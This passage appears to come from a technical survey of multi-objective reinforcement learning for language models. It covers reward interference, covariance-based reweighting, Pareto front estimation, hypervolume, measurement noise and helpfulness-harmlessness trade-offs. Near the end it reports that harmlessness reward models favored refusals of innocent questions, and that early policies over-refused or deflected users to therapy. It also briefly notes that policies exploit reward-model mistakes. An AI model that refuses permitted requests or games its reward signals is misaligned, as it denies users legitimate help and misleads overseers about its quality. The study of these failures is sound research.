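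The average length a response has to beat to count as concise therefore falls whenever the responses get shorter. On the two datasets that include it, the helpfulness score is a word count capped at 150 words for IFEval and 120 for PKU-SafeRLHF, so the results don't show whether the answers helped anyone. The harmlessness score comes from a classifier for toxic language and was already 0.999 before training, which left no room to test it against helpfulness.

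They compared nine ways of weighting the rewards. Five work on the rewards themselves: fixed equal weights, weights that change during training, PAMA, a Lagrangian method that maximizes one reward while holding the others above set targets, and a Tchebycheff method that shifts weight toward rewards far below their best values. The other four, MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO, choose weights using each reward's gradient or loss. They tested four models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and five with 7 or 8 billion.

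In their definition, a reward suffers interference if it falls from its peak by more than both the usual noise and 15% of its range, while another reward improves after that peak. Such a reward can still end far above where it started.

The main comparison ran the nine methods and a new one, COVER, on three small models trained on MATH-500. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other was on Qwen3-1.7B-Base with equal weights. Repeating the experiment with GRPO gave about the same number of cases on the same models.

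The larger models showed the same contrast. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell from a peak of 0.67 to 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and from 0.74 to 0.51 for Ministral-8B, and their responses shrank to about 100 tokens. Qwen3-8B-Base's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 0.31 to 0.80, and its responses shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Those responses may have kept more of the working needed to reach the right answer.

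Equal weights also caused interference on two other datasets. On MBPP, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Coverage, roughly the share of the reference summary's words that the model's summary reproduces, fell from 0.24 to 0.05. Faithfulness, here roughly the share of the model's words that match the reference, rose from 0.16 to 0.79.

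IFEval provides a real case of conflict without much of a trade-off. The word count and conciseness pull length in opposite directions, yet MGDA finished with 1.00 on the first and 0.96 on the second. A response can have 150 words and still be shorter than the average of earlier rollouts. (MGDA paid for this elsewhere, scoring 0.54 for following instructions against 0.69 with equal weights.)

### Training on one reward as a control

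Accuracy sometimes falls late in reinforcement learning even when it is the only reward. To measure this, Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each MATH-500 reward alone, with three runs per setting.

| Rewards used | Final accuracy | Fall in accuracy from peak | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.020 | – | 0.030 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.535 | 0.059 | 0.893 | 505 |
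| Clarity | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.948 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.000 | 0.153 | 0.000 | 2 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 0.992 | 113 |

Accuracy fell more than twice as far in joint training as in training on accuracy alone, so the instability of reinforcement learning explains less than half of the fall. Accuracy also peaked lower in joint training, at about 0.50 instead of 0.59. The control doesn't show whether conciseness or clarity reduced accuracy more. The lengths suggest it was conciseness, but training on clarity alone also erased most of the model's accuracy gains.

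The control also doesn't establish a genuine trade-off. Training on accuracy alone greatly improved clarity and halved response length, so the three goals can improve together to a large extent. It is unknown whether this model could reach an accuracy of 0.535 in 113 tokens.

### Where the covariance fails

If the law were a reliable guide, rewards that fall would have a negative covariance with the combined score. The table shows how often this covariance was negative on the training prompts, with equal weights, and how much each reward changed on separate test prompts.

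| Reward | Prompts with negative covariance | Change from start to end |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, helpfulness (word count) | 42% | −0.04 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness (word count) | 29% | +0.33 |
| XSum, coverage | 1.9% | −0.19 |
| MBPP, programs that pass | 0.0% | −0.14 |
| MATH-500, accuracy | 0.0% | +0.34, after falling 0.14 from its peak |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 0.0% | +0.77 |

Covariance correctly predicted a fall only for helpfulness on IFEval, and the evidence there is weak because the fall of 0.04 had a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, helpfulness rose substantially even though its average covariance was very slightly negative. The large falls on XSum and MBPP, and the fall from the peak on MATH-500, happened with almost no negative covariances.

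On MBPP, the covariance between passing and the combined score could not be negative, even if every correct program were long and every short one wrong. Both rewards are either 0 or 1 and have equal weight, so a program that passes has a combined score of at least 0.5 and a program that fails has at most 0.5. MATH-500 is similar once nearly all responses are clear, because clarity then adds the same amount to nearly every score and only two yes-or-no rewards still vary.

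Correct programs could become rarer even if they never score worse than incorrect ones, because all problems share the model's parameters. On a problem that no rollout solves, the combined scores differ only by length, so training favors shorter programs. The model may then also write shorter programs for problems it could have solved with longer ones. This would lower the pass rate without a negative covariance on any prompt, but the experiments don't isolate the effect.

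Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatches to the law being local and covering only a single step, but that can't be the whole explanation. If at every step the average covariance is positive and the law holds, the reward should keep rising. Either the steps were too large for the approximation, or the training changed probabilities in a way that didn't follow the scores.

Part of the gap could also come from overfitting, since the models were tested on new problems. If 60% of MATH-500 is 300 problems, 315 steps with batches of 32 use each problem more than 30 times. But the run trained on accuracy alone repeated the problems just as often and lost much less.

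### An exact version of the law

The approximation disappears if we replace the combined score with what training actually did to each response. Let ω(y) be the new probability of response y divided by its old probability. The average of ω under the old policy is 1, so

change in J_i = average of ω × r_i − average of r_i = Cov(ω, r_i)

This holds for any step size and any optimizer, as long as the reward scores each response the same before and after the step. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) point out in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that it is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes the average of a trait. The covariance law follows from it when ω is close to 1 + η(s − s̄).

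When accuracy falls on a fixed set of prompts, its covariance with ω must therefore be negative overall, regardless of its covariance with the score. Comparing the two covariances would show where training did not follow the scores.

Soubki and colleagues tested the exact version on a small Qwen2.5 model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Prompts contained hints such as "Another person suggested D", and the only reward was for correct answers. The trained model followed almost every wrong hint in the test in one of three runs when 50% of the training hints were right, and in two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. With less accurate hints, or none, the effect stayed near zero. The sum of the covariances with ω over training matched the measured change to within 0.016 in every condition.

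A second experiment tracked 15 internal features of a 2-billion-parameter model over 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. The predicted and measured changes correlated at 0.98. The team had chosen some features because they correlated with the reward before training, and those features generally increased if the correlation was positive and decreased if it was negative. They leveled off after three to five steps, but correctness kept improving.

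Soubki and colleagues describe their equation as an accounting method, not a forecast, because computing ω requires the updated model. Forecasting from the scores is harder. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a similar covariance formula for entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's output is, and found that its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual changes. The paper suggests that the theory assumes a simpler optimizer than the one that trained the models.

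### Why accuracy fell without gradient conflict

Lu and Jiang also measured the cosines between the rewards' gradients on three models. The cosines were mostly non-negative and moved toward zero during training. They take this as evidence that the rewards were only weakly coupled and that interference doesn't require conflicting gradients.

But if no pair of exact gradients has a negative dot product, a small enough step along their weighted sum can't lower any of the rewards. So the fall in accuracy must come from something the measured cosines don't capture. Possible causes include large steps, the optimizer, and the difference between training and test problems, as with the covariances.

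Noise also shrinks the measured cosines toward zero, and it does so more as a policy settles, because the rollouts become more alike and the true gradients get shorter. A slightly negative cosine could then go unnoticed, even though it would be enough to lower accuracy if the accuracy gradient were much shorter than the conciseness gradient.

Training on one task can also have a large effect on another when the parameter updates for the two tasks are nearly perpendicular. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics alone, its accuracy on science questions rose from 34.9% to 42.5%. Yet the average cosine between the parameter changes from reinforcement learning on different tasks was about 0.00001.

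Studies of multi-task learning also found that gradient conflict predicts results poorly. *ForkMerge* (2023) reports that conflict was not strongly correlated with harm from an added task, and that the harm could be worse when the gradients agreed closely. In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024), the amount of conflict barely correlated with how well tasks generalized.

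### Using covariance to adjust the weights

COVER, short for Covariance-Floor Enforced Reweighting, is Lu and Jiang's method for preventing interference. After each update, it computes the covariance between each reward and the clipped advantage, within each prompt, and averages over the batch. It smooths this average over time and compares it with a target. If the smoothed value is below the target, COVER raises the reward's weight:

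new weight = old weight × exp(0.05 × shortfall)

If every reward meets its target, COVER leaves the weights unchanged. It never lowers a weight directly, although raising one shrinks the others' shares of the total. Because the targets are positive, COVER can raise a reward's weight before its covariance turns negative.

In single runs on MATH-500, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base fell by 0.04 from its peak with COVER and by 0.14 with equal weights. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, accuracy fell by 0.04 with COVER and 0.20 with equal weights, and COVER reached the highest final accuracy of any method, 0.65. A separate experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base varied the accuracy target and averaged the results over three runs.

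| Target | Final share of weight on accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Final conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weights) | 33% | 0.358 | 0.149 | 0.959 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 0.351 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 0.389 | 0.128 | 0.946 |
| 0.30 | 61% | 0.383 | 0.117 | 0.863 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 0.435 | 0.101 | 0.859 |

The smoothed covariance for accuracy usually lay between 0.05 and 0.16. A target of 0.15, which is within that range, didn't help. Higher targets did help, but the covariance never reached them, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. With those targets, COVER was close to a schedule that steadily gives accuracy more weight, so its gains are weak evidence that covariance shows when to intervene. A fixed weight of, say, 60% on accuracy might work as well.

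On IFEval, Lu and Jiang compared COVER with fixed weights equal to COVER's average weights. COVER scored higher for following instructions (0.714 against 0.676) and conciseness (0.890 against 0.863), but lower for helpfulness (0.729 against 0.764). The timing of changes in the weights may therefore have mattered.

COVER also reduced the loss on MBPP from 0.141 to 0.090, while conciseness dropped from 0.864 to 0.720. It didn't prevent the drop in coverage on XSum. Coverage fell by nearly half in the first ten steps, when COVER had raised coverage's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a target of 0.10 raised final accuracy from 0.30 to 0.45, but results varied widely between runs at higher targets. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that COVER protects one reward by sacrificing conciseness and doesn't improve all the rewards at once.

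### Why might some models avoid interference?

The covariance law doesn't explain why Qwen2.5 lost accuracy under almost every method and Qwen3 under almost none. For this, Lu and Jiang turn to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition,

½ × |∇V|² ≥ μ × (V* − V)

where V is the expected combined score, ∇V is its gradient, V* is the best possible score and μ is a constant. If μ is positive, the gradient can be zero only at the best score, so training can't stall at a poor policy. They derive the value

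μ = (1/2B) × (p*/(1 − p*) × s* × γ − 2Bσ)

Here p* is the probability of the best response, s* is its score and B is an upper limit on the size of any score. σ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the model's raw scores for the next token. γ is larger when the gradients from different tokens in a response point in similar directions. On this account, a model trains well if it already gives the best response fairly often and its tokens' gradients reinforce one another. A model without these advantages may get stuck at a policy that satisfies only the easy rewards.

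But the formula can't support this explanation, because μ is never positive under the paper's assumptions. One assumption caps every token's probability at 1 − ε. For a response of L tokens, p*/(1 − p*) is then at most 1/(Lε), and γ is at most about √L × ε × σ. Since s* is at most B, the first term in the brackets is at most about Bσ/√L, which is always smaller than the 2Bσ subtracted from it. When μ is negative, every policy meets the condition, so it doesn't separate Qwen2.5 from Qwen3.

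The general idea could still be right, but testing it would require token gradients that Lu and Jiang say take too much compute to calculate for modern models. They also note that even a positive μ would guarantee improvement only in the combined score, which can rise while one of its rewards falls.

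## How is a Pareto front estimated, and what does its shape prove?

The measures so far describe a sample of responses or the next training step, but whether rewards really trade off depends on the best policies a model can reach. To study those policies, researchers train a model with several weightings of the rewards and compare the resulting policies.

Lee and colleagues followed the usual procedure. For each pair of rewards, they used 11 weightings, from 0% to 100% on the first reward in steps of 10%. At each weighting, a policy answered test prompts and the reward models scored its answers. The average scores at each weighting give one point, and the estimated front is the set of points that no other point dominates.

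In one prompt, the user asked which animals they could hunt for fun. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks and other game. With equal weights, it also advised the user to check local laws and get a license. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer.

### Getting a policy for each weighting

The most direct way to estimate a Pareto front is to train a separate policy for each weighting of the reward's parts. On BeaverTails, the 11 runs for harmlessness and helpfulness took 102 GPU hours with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

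Rewarded soups, which Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2023, need only one run per reward. To get a policy with weight w on the first reward, the developer averages the parameters of the two trained models:

parameters = w × (model trained on reward 1) + (1 − w) × (model trained on reward 2)

This took 18.5 GPU hours, and adding more weightings requires no further training. Both models must share an architecture and a starting point, and training does not ensure that averages of them work well. Bone Soups, a 2025 variant, first trains the two models on uneven mixtures of the rewards, such as 70% and 30%. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its front collapsed for some mixtures.

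A third approach trains one model that takes the weighting as an input. Lee and colleagues' own method, MAESTRO, puts the weighting in the prompt, as in "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." The weights vary from prompt to prompt during training, and MAESTRO shifts them toward the weightings the model currently handles worst. MAESTRO took 9.0 GPU hours, about as many as one of the 11 separate runs.

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller model and leaves the main model unchanged. The smaller model takes the weighting as an input and adjusts the main model's probabilities for each next token. A model with 7 billion parameters can steer one with 65 billion this way. Training takes little compute, but both models must run to generate each answer.

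### Hypervolume and exchange rates

Researchers often summarize a front by its hypervolume. With two rewards, this is the area that the front dominates, down to a chosen reference point. Take three policies with average rewards of (0.2, 0.9), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.3), and a reference point of (0, 0). The area splits into three vertical strips:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18 + 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.55

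The slopes between neighboring points are exchange rates between the two rewards. From the first policy to the second, reward 1 rises by 0.4 and reward 2 falls by 0.2, which is a slope of −0.5. Reward 2 therefore falls by half a point for each point gained in reward 1. From the second policy to the third, the slope is about −1.33, so the same gain in reward 1 lowers reward 2 by nearly three times as much. The slopes also determine which policy has the highest weighted sum for a given set of weights. The middle policy does if reward 1 has between 33% and 57% of the weight.

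An exchange rate depends on the units of the two rewards. If a developer multiplies reward 2 by ten, the first slope becomes −5, although the policies are the same.

Hypervolume is less sensitive to units, because multiplying a reward by ten multiplies every method's hypervolume by ten (if the reference point is rescaled too). But the choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. For example, if method A consists of the three policies above and method B reaches (0.5, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.65), then with the reference point at (0, 0), B has a hypervolume of 0.53 and A has 0.55. With the reference point at (0.2, 0.3), B has 0.22 and A has 0.16, because A's two extreme policies no longer add any area.

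Lee and colleagues set the reference point from the data. For each reward, they take the lowest average that any method gets at any weighting, then subtract 10% of the range. Under this rule, adding a poor method can change the order of two better ones. B leads A by 0.29 to 0.25, but if we add a third method that scores (0, 0), the reference point drops and A leads by 0.72 to 0.67.

Stretching a scale unevenly can also change whether A or B has the larger hypervolume. Suppose that each policy's responses all get the same score and that a developer squares reward 2. Measured from (0, 0), A's hypervolume becomes 0.385 and B's about 0.405. Developers often make such choices of scale. For example, Lee and colleagues score humor by a classifier's logit, which has no upper limit, rather than its probability, which can't exceed 1.

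The reference point makes a large difference in *APEX* (2026), a study of an image generator with four rewards. One rewards legible text, and the other three (PickScore, DeQA and an aesthetic score) reward how good the image looks. *APEX* uses the untrained model as the reference point. Each trained model is a single point, so its hypervolume is the product of its improvements over the untrained model on the four rewards, each divided by a constant. The last column gives the hypervolume for the same scores with zero as the reference point.

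| Training | Text | PickScore | DeQA | Aesthetics | Hypervolume from untrained model (× 100,000) | Hypervolume from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 21.72 | 4.07 | 5.39 | – | 0.22 |
| Text reward only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Equal weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 | 0.38 |

APEX's hypervolume is 11 times that of equal weights when the reference point is the untrained model, but only about 8% higher when the reference point is zero. With the untrained model as the reference point, the model trained on text alone gets 0.00 because two of its scores fell slightly below the untrained model's, one of them by only 0.01. APEX doesn't dominate equal weights, since its text score is lower. All of these numbers come from single runs.

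### An estimated front is a lower bound

Every point on an estimated front belongs to a policy that someone has produced. Apart from measurement error, the true front must therefore lie on or beyond the estimated one, and better training may move the estimate outward but not inward.

Lee and colleagues' results show how much estimates of a Pareto front can differ. The table compares the hypervolumes of five methods that started from the same model and used the same reward models. RiC writes target scores into the prompt and uses supervised training, and Panacea builds the weighting into some of the model's parameters. The GPU hours in the table are for harmlessness and helpfulness.

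| Method | GPU hours | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humor and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 5.54 | 0.92 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 6.98 | 1.47 |
| RiC | 20.1 | 6.60 | 4.55 | 1.32 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 7.72 | 4.46 | 0.79 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 8.87 | 1.48 |

A researcher who had tried only rewarded soups would have estimated much worse exchange rates for some policies than MAESTRO achieved. MAESTRO's front also matched or exceeded the front from separate training runs. Where it exceeded that front, the separate runs had not reached the best results the model could achieve, unless MAESTRO had moved further from its starting point.

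Hypervolume also doesn't measure whether a policy suits the weighting the user asked for. Lee and colleagues therefore also average the weighted score at the requested weights. For summaries, Panacea had the lowest hypervolume but the highest average weighted score.

A front that shrinks to a point is also ambiguous, because it could mean that one policy is best on both rewards or that training failed to respond to the weights. MAESTRO's front shrank to a point for the only pair of summary rewards on which separate runs also reached similar scores, which makes a lack of trade-off more likely. But when Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO, another prompt-based method, its front for harmlessness and helpfulness also collapsed, even though other methods found a wide range of policies for those rewards. The original MO-ODPO study, which used a larger model and more training, had reported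 a wide front.

As in the disc example, rewards can rise together until the policy gets near the true front. In *APEX*, training on PickScore alone raised all four scores, so the untrained model can't have been on the front. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, training an image generator on CLIP alone raised CLIP by 3.4% after 200 steps, while two human-preference scores fell by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3% and the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. The paper takes this as evidence of intrinsic conflict. But the run gave the preference scores no weight, so it doesn't show that training on all three scores would have lowered any of them.

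### Why a dent comes from the search

Suppose training finds policies at (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3), and a weighting in between finds (0.5, 0.5). The front seems to dent inward, as if the rewards made balanced policies especially hard to reach.

A developer can fill this dent without any training. Before each response, the system picks the first policy with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q. The average of each reward is then

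J_i = q × J_i(first policy) + (1 − q) × J_i(second policy)

With q = 4/7, the averages are 0.5 and about 0.64, which beats (0.5, 0.5). The developer can reach every point on the straight line between the two policies' averages by varying q. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, so a dent in an estimated front shows that the search missed something and gives no information about the rewards.

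The argument assumes that the developer allows random choices and cares about average rewards. It also assumes that the system can use both policies. A single network may not be able to imitate the mixture, so weighted sums can still miss balanced solutions when only one network is used. The argument still holds under a KL budget, because the mixture's KL divergence is at most the weighted average of the two policies' divergences.

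Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved a stronger result for policies that make a new random choice at every step, based only on the current state. The achievable averages of these policies form a convex set if there are finitely many states and actions, rewards are bounded, and each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by a constant factor. Researchers had long believed that the set could have an irregular shape. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) adds that the set is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

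The simpler argument is enough for a language model because the state includes all the text so far. A flexible enough network can therefore reproduce any mixture of two policies exactly through its next-token probabilities.

Convexity also means that each point on the front maximizes some weighted sum. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) notes that policies found with weighted sums are therefore enough to build the whole front, as long as randomization is allowed. But a weighted sum alone may not find the points between those policies. If (0.2, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.3) are the corners of a flat side, a weight of 46% on reward 1 leads to the first and a weight of 47% leads to the second. The points between them score as well as the corners only at a weight of about 46.2%, and at that weight the sum doesn't favor any point on the side.

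Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a bonus for randomness, which rounds off the corners so that a small change in the weights causes a small change in the policy. The KL penalty in ordinary language-model training has a similar effect.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, object that fronts in language-model training may curve inward and that weighted sums can't reach the middle of such a front. Mixing answers this objection for average rewards, which they also use to define their goal, but the objection holds for single responses. If three responses score (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4), none dominates another, yet no weighting ranks the third first. Gu and colleagues use scored responses as training examples, so the problem can affect which examples a developer selects.

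Mixing may also fail to give users what they want. In the dog example, a policy could give the full page of advice half the time and the two-sentence answer the other half. It would average 7.5 for helpfulness and 5.5 for concision, but no user would get an answer with those scores. If a developer requires every response to meet a minimum on both rewards, a plot of averages can't show whether a policy meets that requirement.

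### Points on the front look too good

Researchers choose the points on an estimated front for their high measured scores, and some of those scores are high by luck. *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise* (2023) describes three resulting errors. A policy on the true front can look dominated, a dominated policy can look non-dominated, and a developer can pick one policy when another is really better.

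Measurement noise alone can create a Pareto front. Suppose 11 weightings produce equally good policies and the measurement errors in the two rewards are independent. On average, about three of the 11 points will be undominated (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/11 ≈ 3.02). These points will slope downward, because any two undominated points with different scores must each be better on one reward. A downward slope is therefore evidence of a trade-off only if the differences between the points are larger than the noise.

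*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) shows the effect in a simulation with noisy measurements. The study measured selected points from an apparent front 100 more times each. The new measurements formed a cloud for each point, and the original front ran along the edges of these clouds, where noise made the results look best.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much the best-looking of K candidates is overrated on a single score. Leaving out errors that all the candidates share, it is

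overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the average maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. For 11 candidates, κ is about 1.59. If σ is 0.05 and half of the variance is real, the best-looking policy's score is about 0.04 too high. On a front, this applies most directly to the policies that seem best on each reward.

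Measuring the chosen policies again removes this bias. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) tried to improve the software around a language-model agent and remeasured three versions it had selected. Their scores fell from 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 at selection to 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 on fresh measurements. For a Pareto front, a researcher can use one set of prompts to decide which policies are undominated and another to report their scores.

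Researchers also need to train with several seeds, because fresh prompts don't correct for luck in training. Over five seeds, MAESTRO's hypervolume for harmlessness and helpfulness was 10.59 (standard deviation 0.22), clearly above Bone Soups' 9.48 (0.11). For summaries, the two methods tied at 1.48 (0.11) and 1.47 (0.03).

Each point should also have a confidence region. With two rewards, this is usually an ellipse, tilted if the errors in the two averages are correlated. A 95% ellipse extends about 2.45 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 for a single score, because it has to contain both true averages. An ellipse based only on test prompts describes one trained model, and another training run with the same reward weights could fall outside it.

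Hypervolume has the same upward bias, because a point that scores too high by chance adds area, while one that scores too low often adds nothing. Measuring more weightings can also raise hypervolume but never lower it. A model that takes the weighting as an input can produce 100 points as easily as 11, so a fair comparison uses the same number of weightings and test prompts for each method.

### Equal KL penalties don't give equal KL budgets

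A policy that has moved further from its starting point may score higher on both rewards for that reason alone. Methods therefore need to be compared at the same KL budget, but many developers only use the same KL penalty coefficient β.

For small changes, the KL divergence that results from a given coefficient is about

KL ≈ Var(s) / (2β²)

where s is the combined score. Suppose two rewards each have a variance of 1 and correlate at −0.65, similar to what Lee and colleagues found for harmlessness and helpfulness. With all the weight on one reward, s has a variance of 1. With equal weights, the rewards partly cancel and the variance is only 0.175, so the policy's KL divergence is less than a fifth as large.

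This changes the shape of the front. By the covariance law, and in units of 1/β, training on the first reward alone raises it by 1 and lowers the second by 0.65. Equal weights raise both by 0.175, which puts that policy on the straight line between the two single-reward policies. If the equal-weights policy had the same KL budget as the other two, it would gain about 0.42 on both rewards, and the front would bulge outward.

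Lee and colleagues used the same coefficient for MAESTRO as for the methods that train separate models, and they note that its effective strength may differ between the two. Lowering the coefficient improved MAESTRO's front, but those runs also had a higher KL target, which may explain part of the gain.

In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Alpaca 7B with several weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness. In every run, a controller adjusted the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near 0.1. They compared ordinary GRPO with a method that prepares the model for best-of-4 sampling, in which the system writes four responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

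With one response per prompt, the new method did no better than ordinary training, but its front was further out with best-of-4 sampling.

A toy problem from the same paper shows why. A response is a number y between 0 and 1, and the rewards are 1 − y² and 1 − (1 − y)². Training on their average leads to y = 0.5, which scores 0.75 on both. A policy that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability averages 0.5 on each. But if one user keeps the best of four responses by the first reward and another does so by the second, each averages about 0.94, because a user gets a perfect response unless all four are the wrong number. A front measured on single responses would therefore rank the two policies in the wrong order for these users.

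### Scoring with different reward models

A policy can raise its score by exploiting a reward model's mistakes, which makes the front look better than it is. To check for this, researchers score the responses with reward models that were not used in training. Takakura and colleagues trained with 4-billion-parameter reward models and did the final scoring with 32-billion-parameter ones. Both came from the Qwen family, so they may share some mistakes.

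Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses from every method with one new reward model for harmlessness and another for helpfulness. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both dialogue datasets, but RiC's front fell well inside those of the methods trained by reinforcement learning. RiC learns to reproduce target scores from particular reward models, which Lee and colleagues suggest makes it more dependent on those models than the other methods are.

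The check also changed the shape of the front on HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset where the original harmlessness model rewarded refusals of innocent questions. The new model penalized those refusals, and policies with most of the weight on harmlessness then scored worse on both rewards for every method. Part of the apparent trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness therefore came from a mistake in one reward model. The problem didn't arise on BeaverTails, where the prompts are harmful and refusing is often right.

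## Do helpfulness and harmlessness have to trade off?

A faulty reward model, like the one that favored refusals on HH-RLHF, is one of four possible sources of conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Each source needs a different remedy.

| Source of the conflict | How to check |
|---|---|
| The request | Have an expert write the best answer they can, and see whether it does well on both rewards |
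| The preference data | Have people rate the same responses separately for each quality |
| The reward model | Rescore the responses with other reward models or with people |
| The training of the policy | Try other methods and weights within the same KL budget, and see whether any of them improves both rewards |

Two examples from Vu and colleagues show the difference between a conflict in the request and one in the reward model. When a user asked for a senator's home address, one response scored 10 points higher than another for helpfulness and 45 points lower for harmlessness. Giving the address would both satisfy the user and do the harm, so this conflict is in the request. In a conversation about phishing, a refusal that offered legitimate help scored 11.8 for helpfulness and 12.3 for harmlessness, while a bare refusal scored −5.1 and 18.5. An offer of legitimate help is hardly harmful,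 so the six-point gap in harmlessness probably comes from the reward model.

### What the early experiments measured

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic collected the comparisons that became HH-RLHF. For one part of the data, crowdworkers asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the better of two replies. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one. The researchers then trained reward models on different mixtures of the two parts. Models trained on only one part did much worse than chance on the other.

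A result below chance means that a model trained on one part picks the wrong response on the other more often than not. The two sets of labels are still compatible because they cover different requests. A reward model can score full answers higher for ordinary requests and refusals higher for harmful ones, as long as it can tell the requests apart.

The trade-off was smaller in larger models. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters, but by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues warned that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

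Some of the trouble came from how the team had collected the data. Early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Because crowdworkers had picked the more harmful reply, the models learned what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough to get a very high harmlessness score. Training on more helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem. The team also planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply, such as one that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it.

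In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers judged the same responses on both helpfulness and safety. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Some of the disagreement in ordinary preference data may therefore come from people weighing the two qualities differently.

The team trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, which they called the cost. The policy then had to maximize average helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. In practice, it trained on

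helpfulness − λ × cost

where λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

They applied this to Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new data for each. Human comparisons gave the final model an Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. By the usual Elo formula, that corresponds to beating Alpaca in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The share of harmful responses fell from 53% to 2.5%.

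Alpaca-7B was therefore far from its Pareto front, although the result doesn't show whether the front slopes. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well on both goals as the changing λ. That may be because the values were far apart. If the changing λ settles at some value, the resulting policy should also be optimal with λ fixed at that value.

### Do the two goals interfere inside a reward model?

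In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF. They trained three sizes each of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, two families of small language models, on the helpfulness data, the harmlessness data or both, with three random seeds for each combination. They then tested the reward models on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks. The table shows how often the models preferred the correct response in four of these tasks.

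| Task | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (XSTest) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answering innocent requests that sound harmful (XSTest) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |
| Following easy instructions (AlpacaEval) | 17.8% | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Rejecting attractive answers to a slightly different instruction (LLMBar) | 74.3% | 23.5% | 21.4% |

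They summarize the losses from joint training with retention, which is the share of items the mixed model got right out of those that at least one of the two single-goal models got right. Retention averaged 0.57 on the helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on the harmlessness tasks.

These averages are hard to interpret. If all three models guessed at random between two responses, retention would be 0.5. Retention also varies widely, from 0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval comparisons to 0.24 on the LLMBar task in the table.

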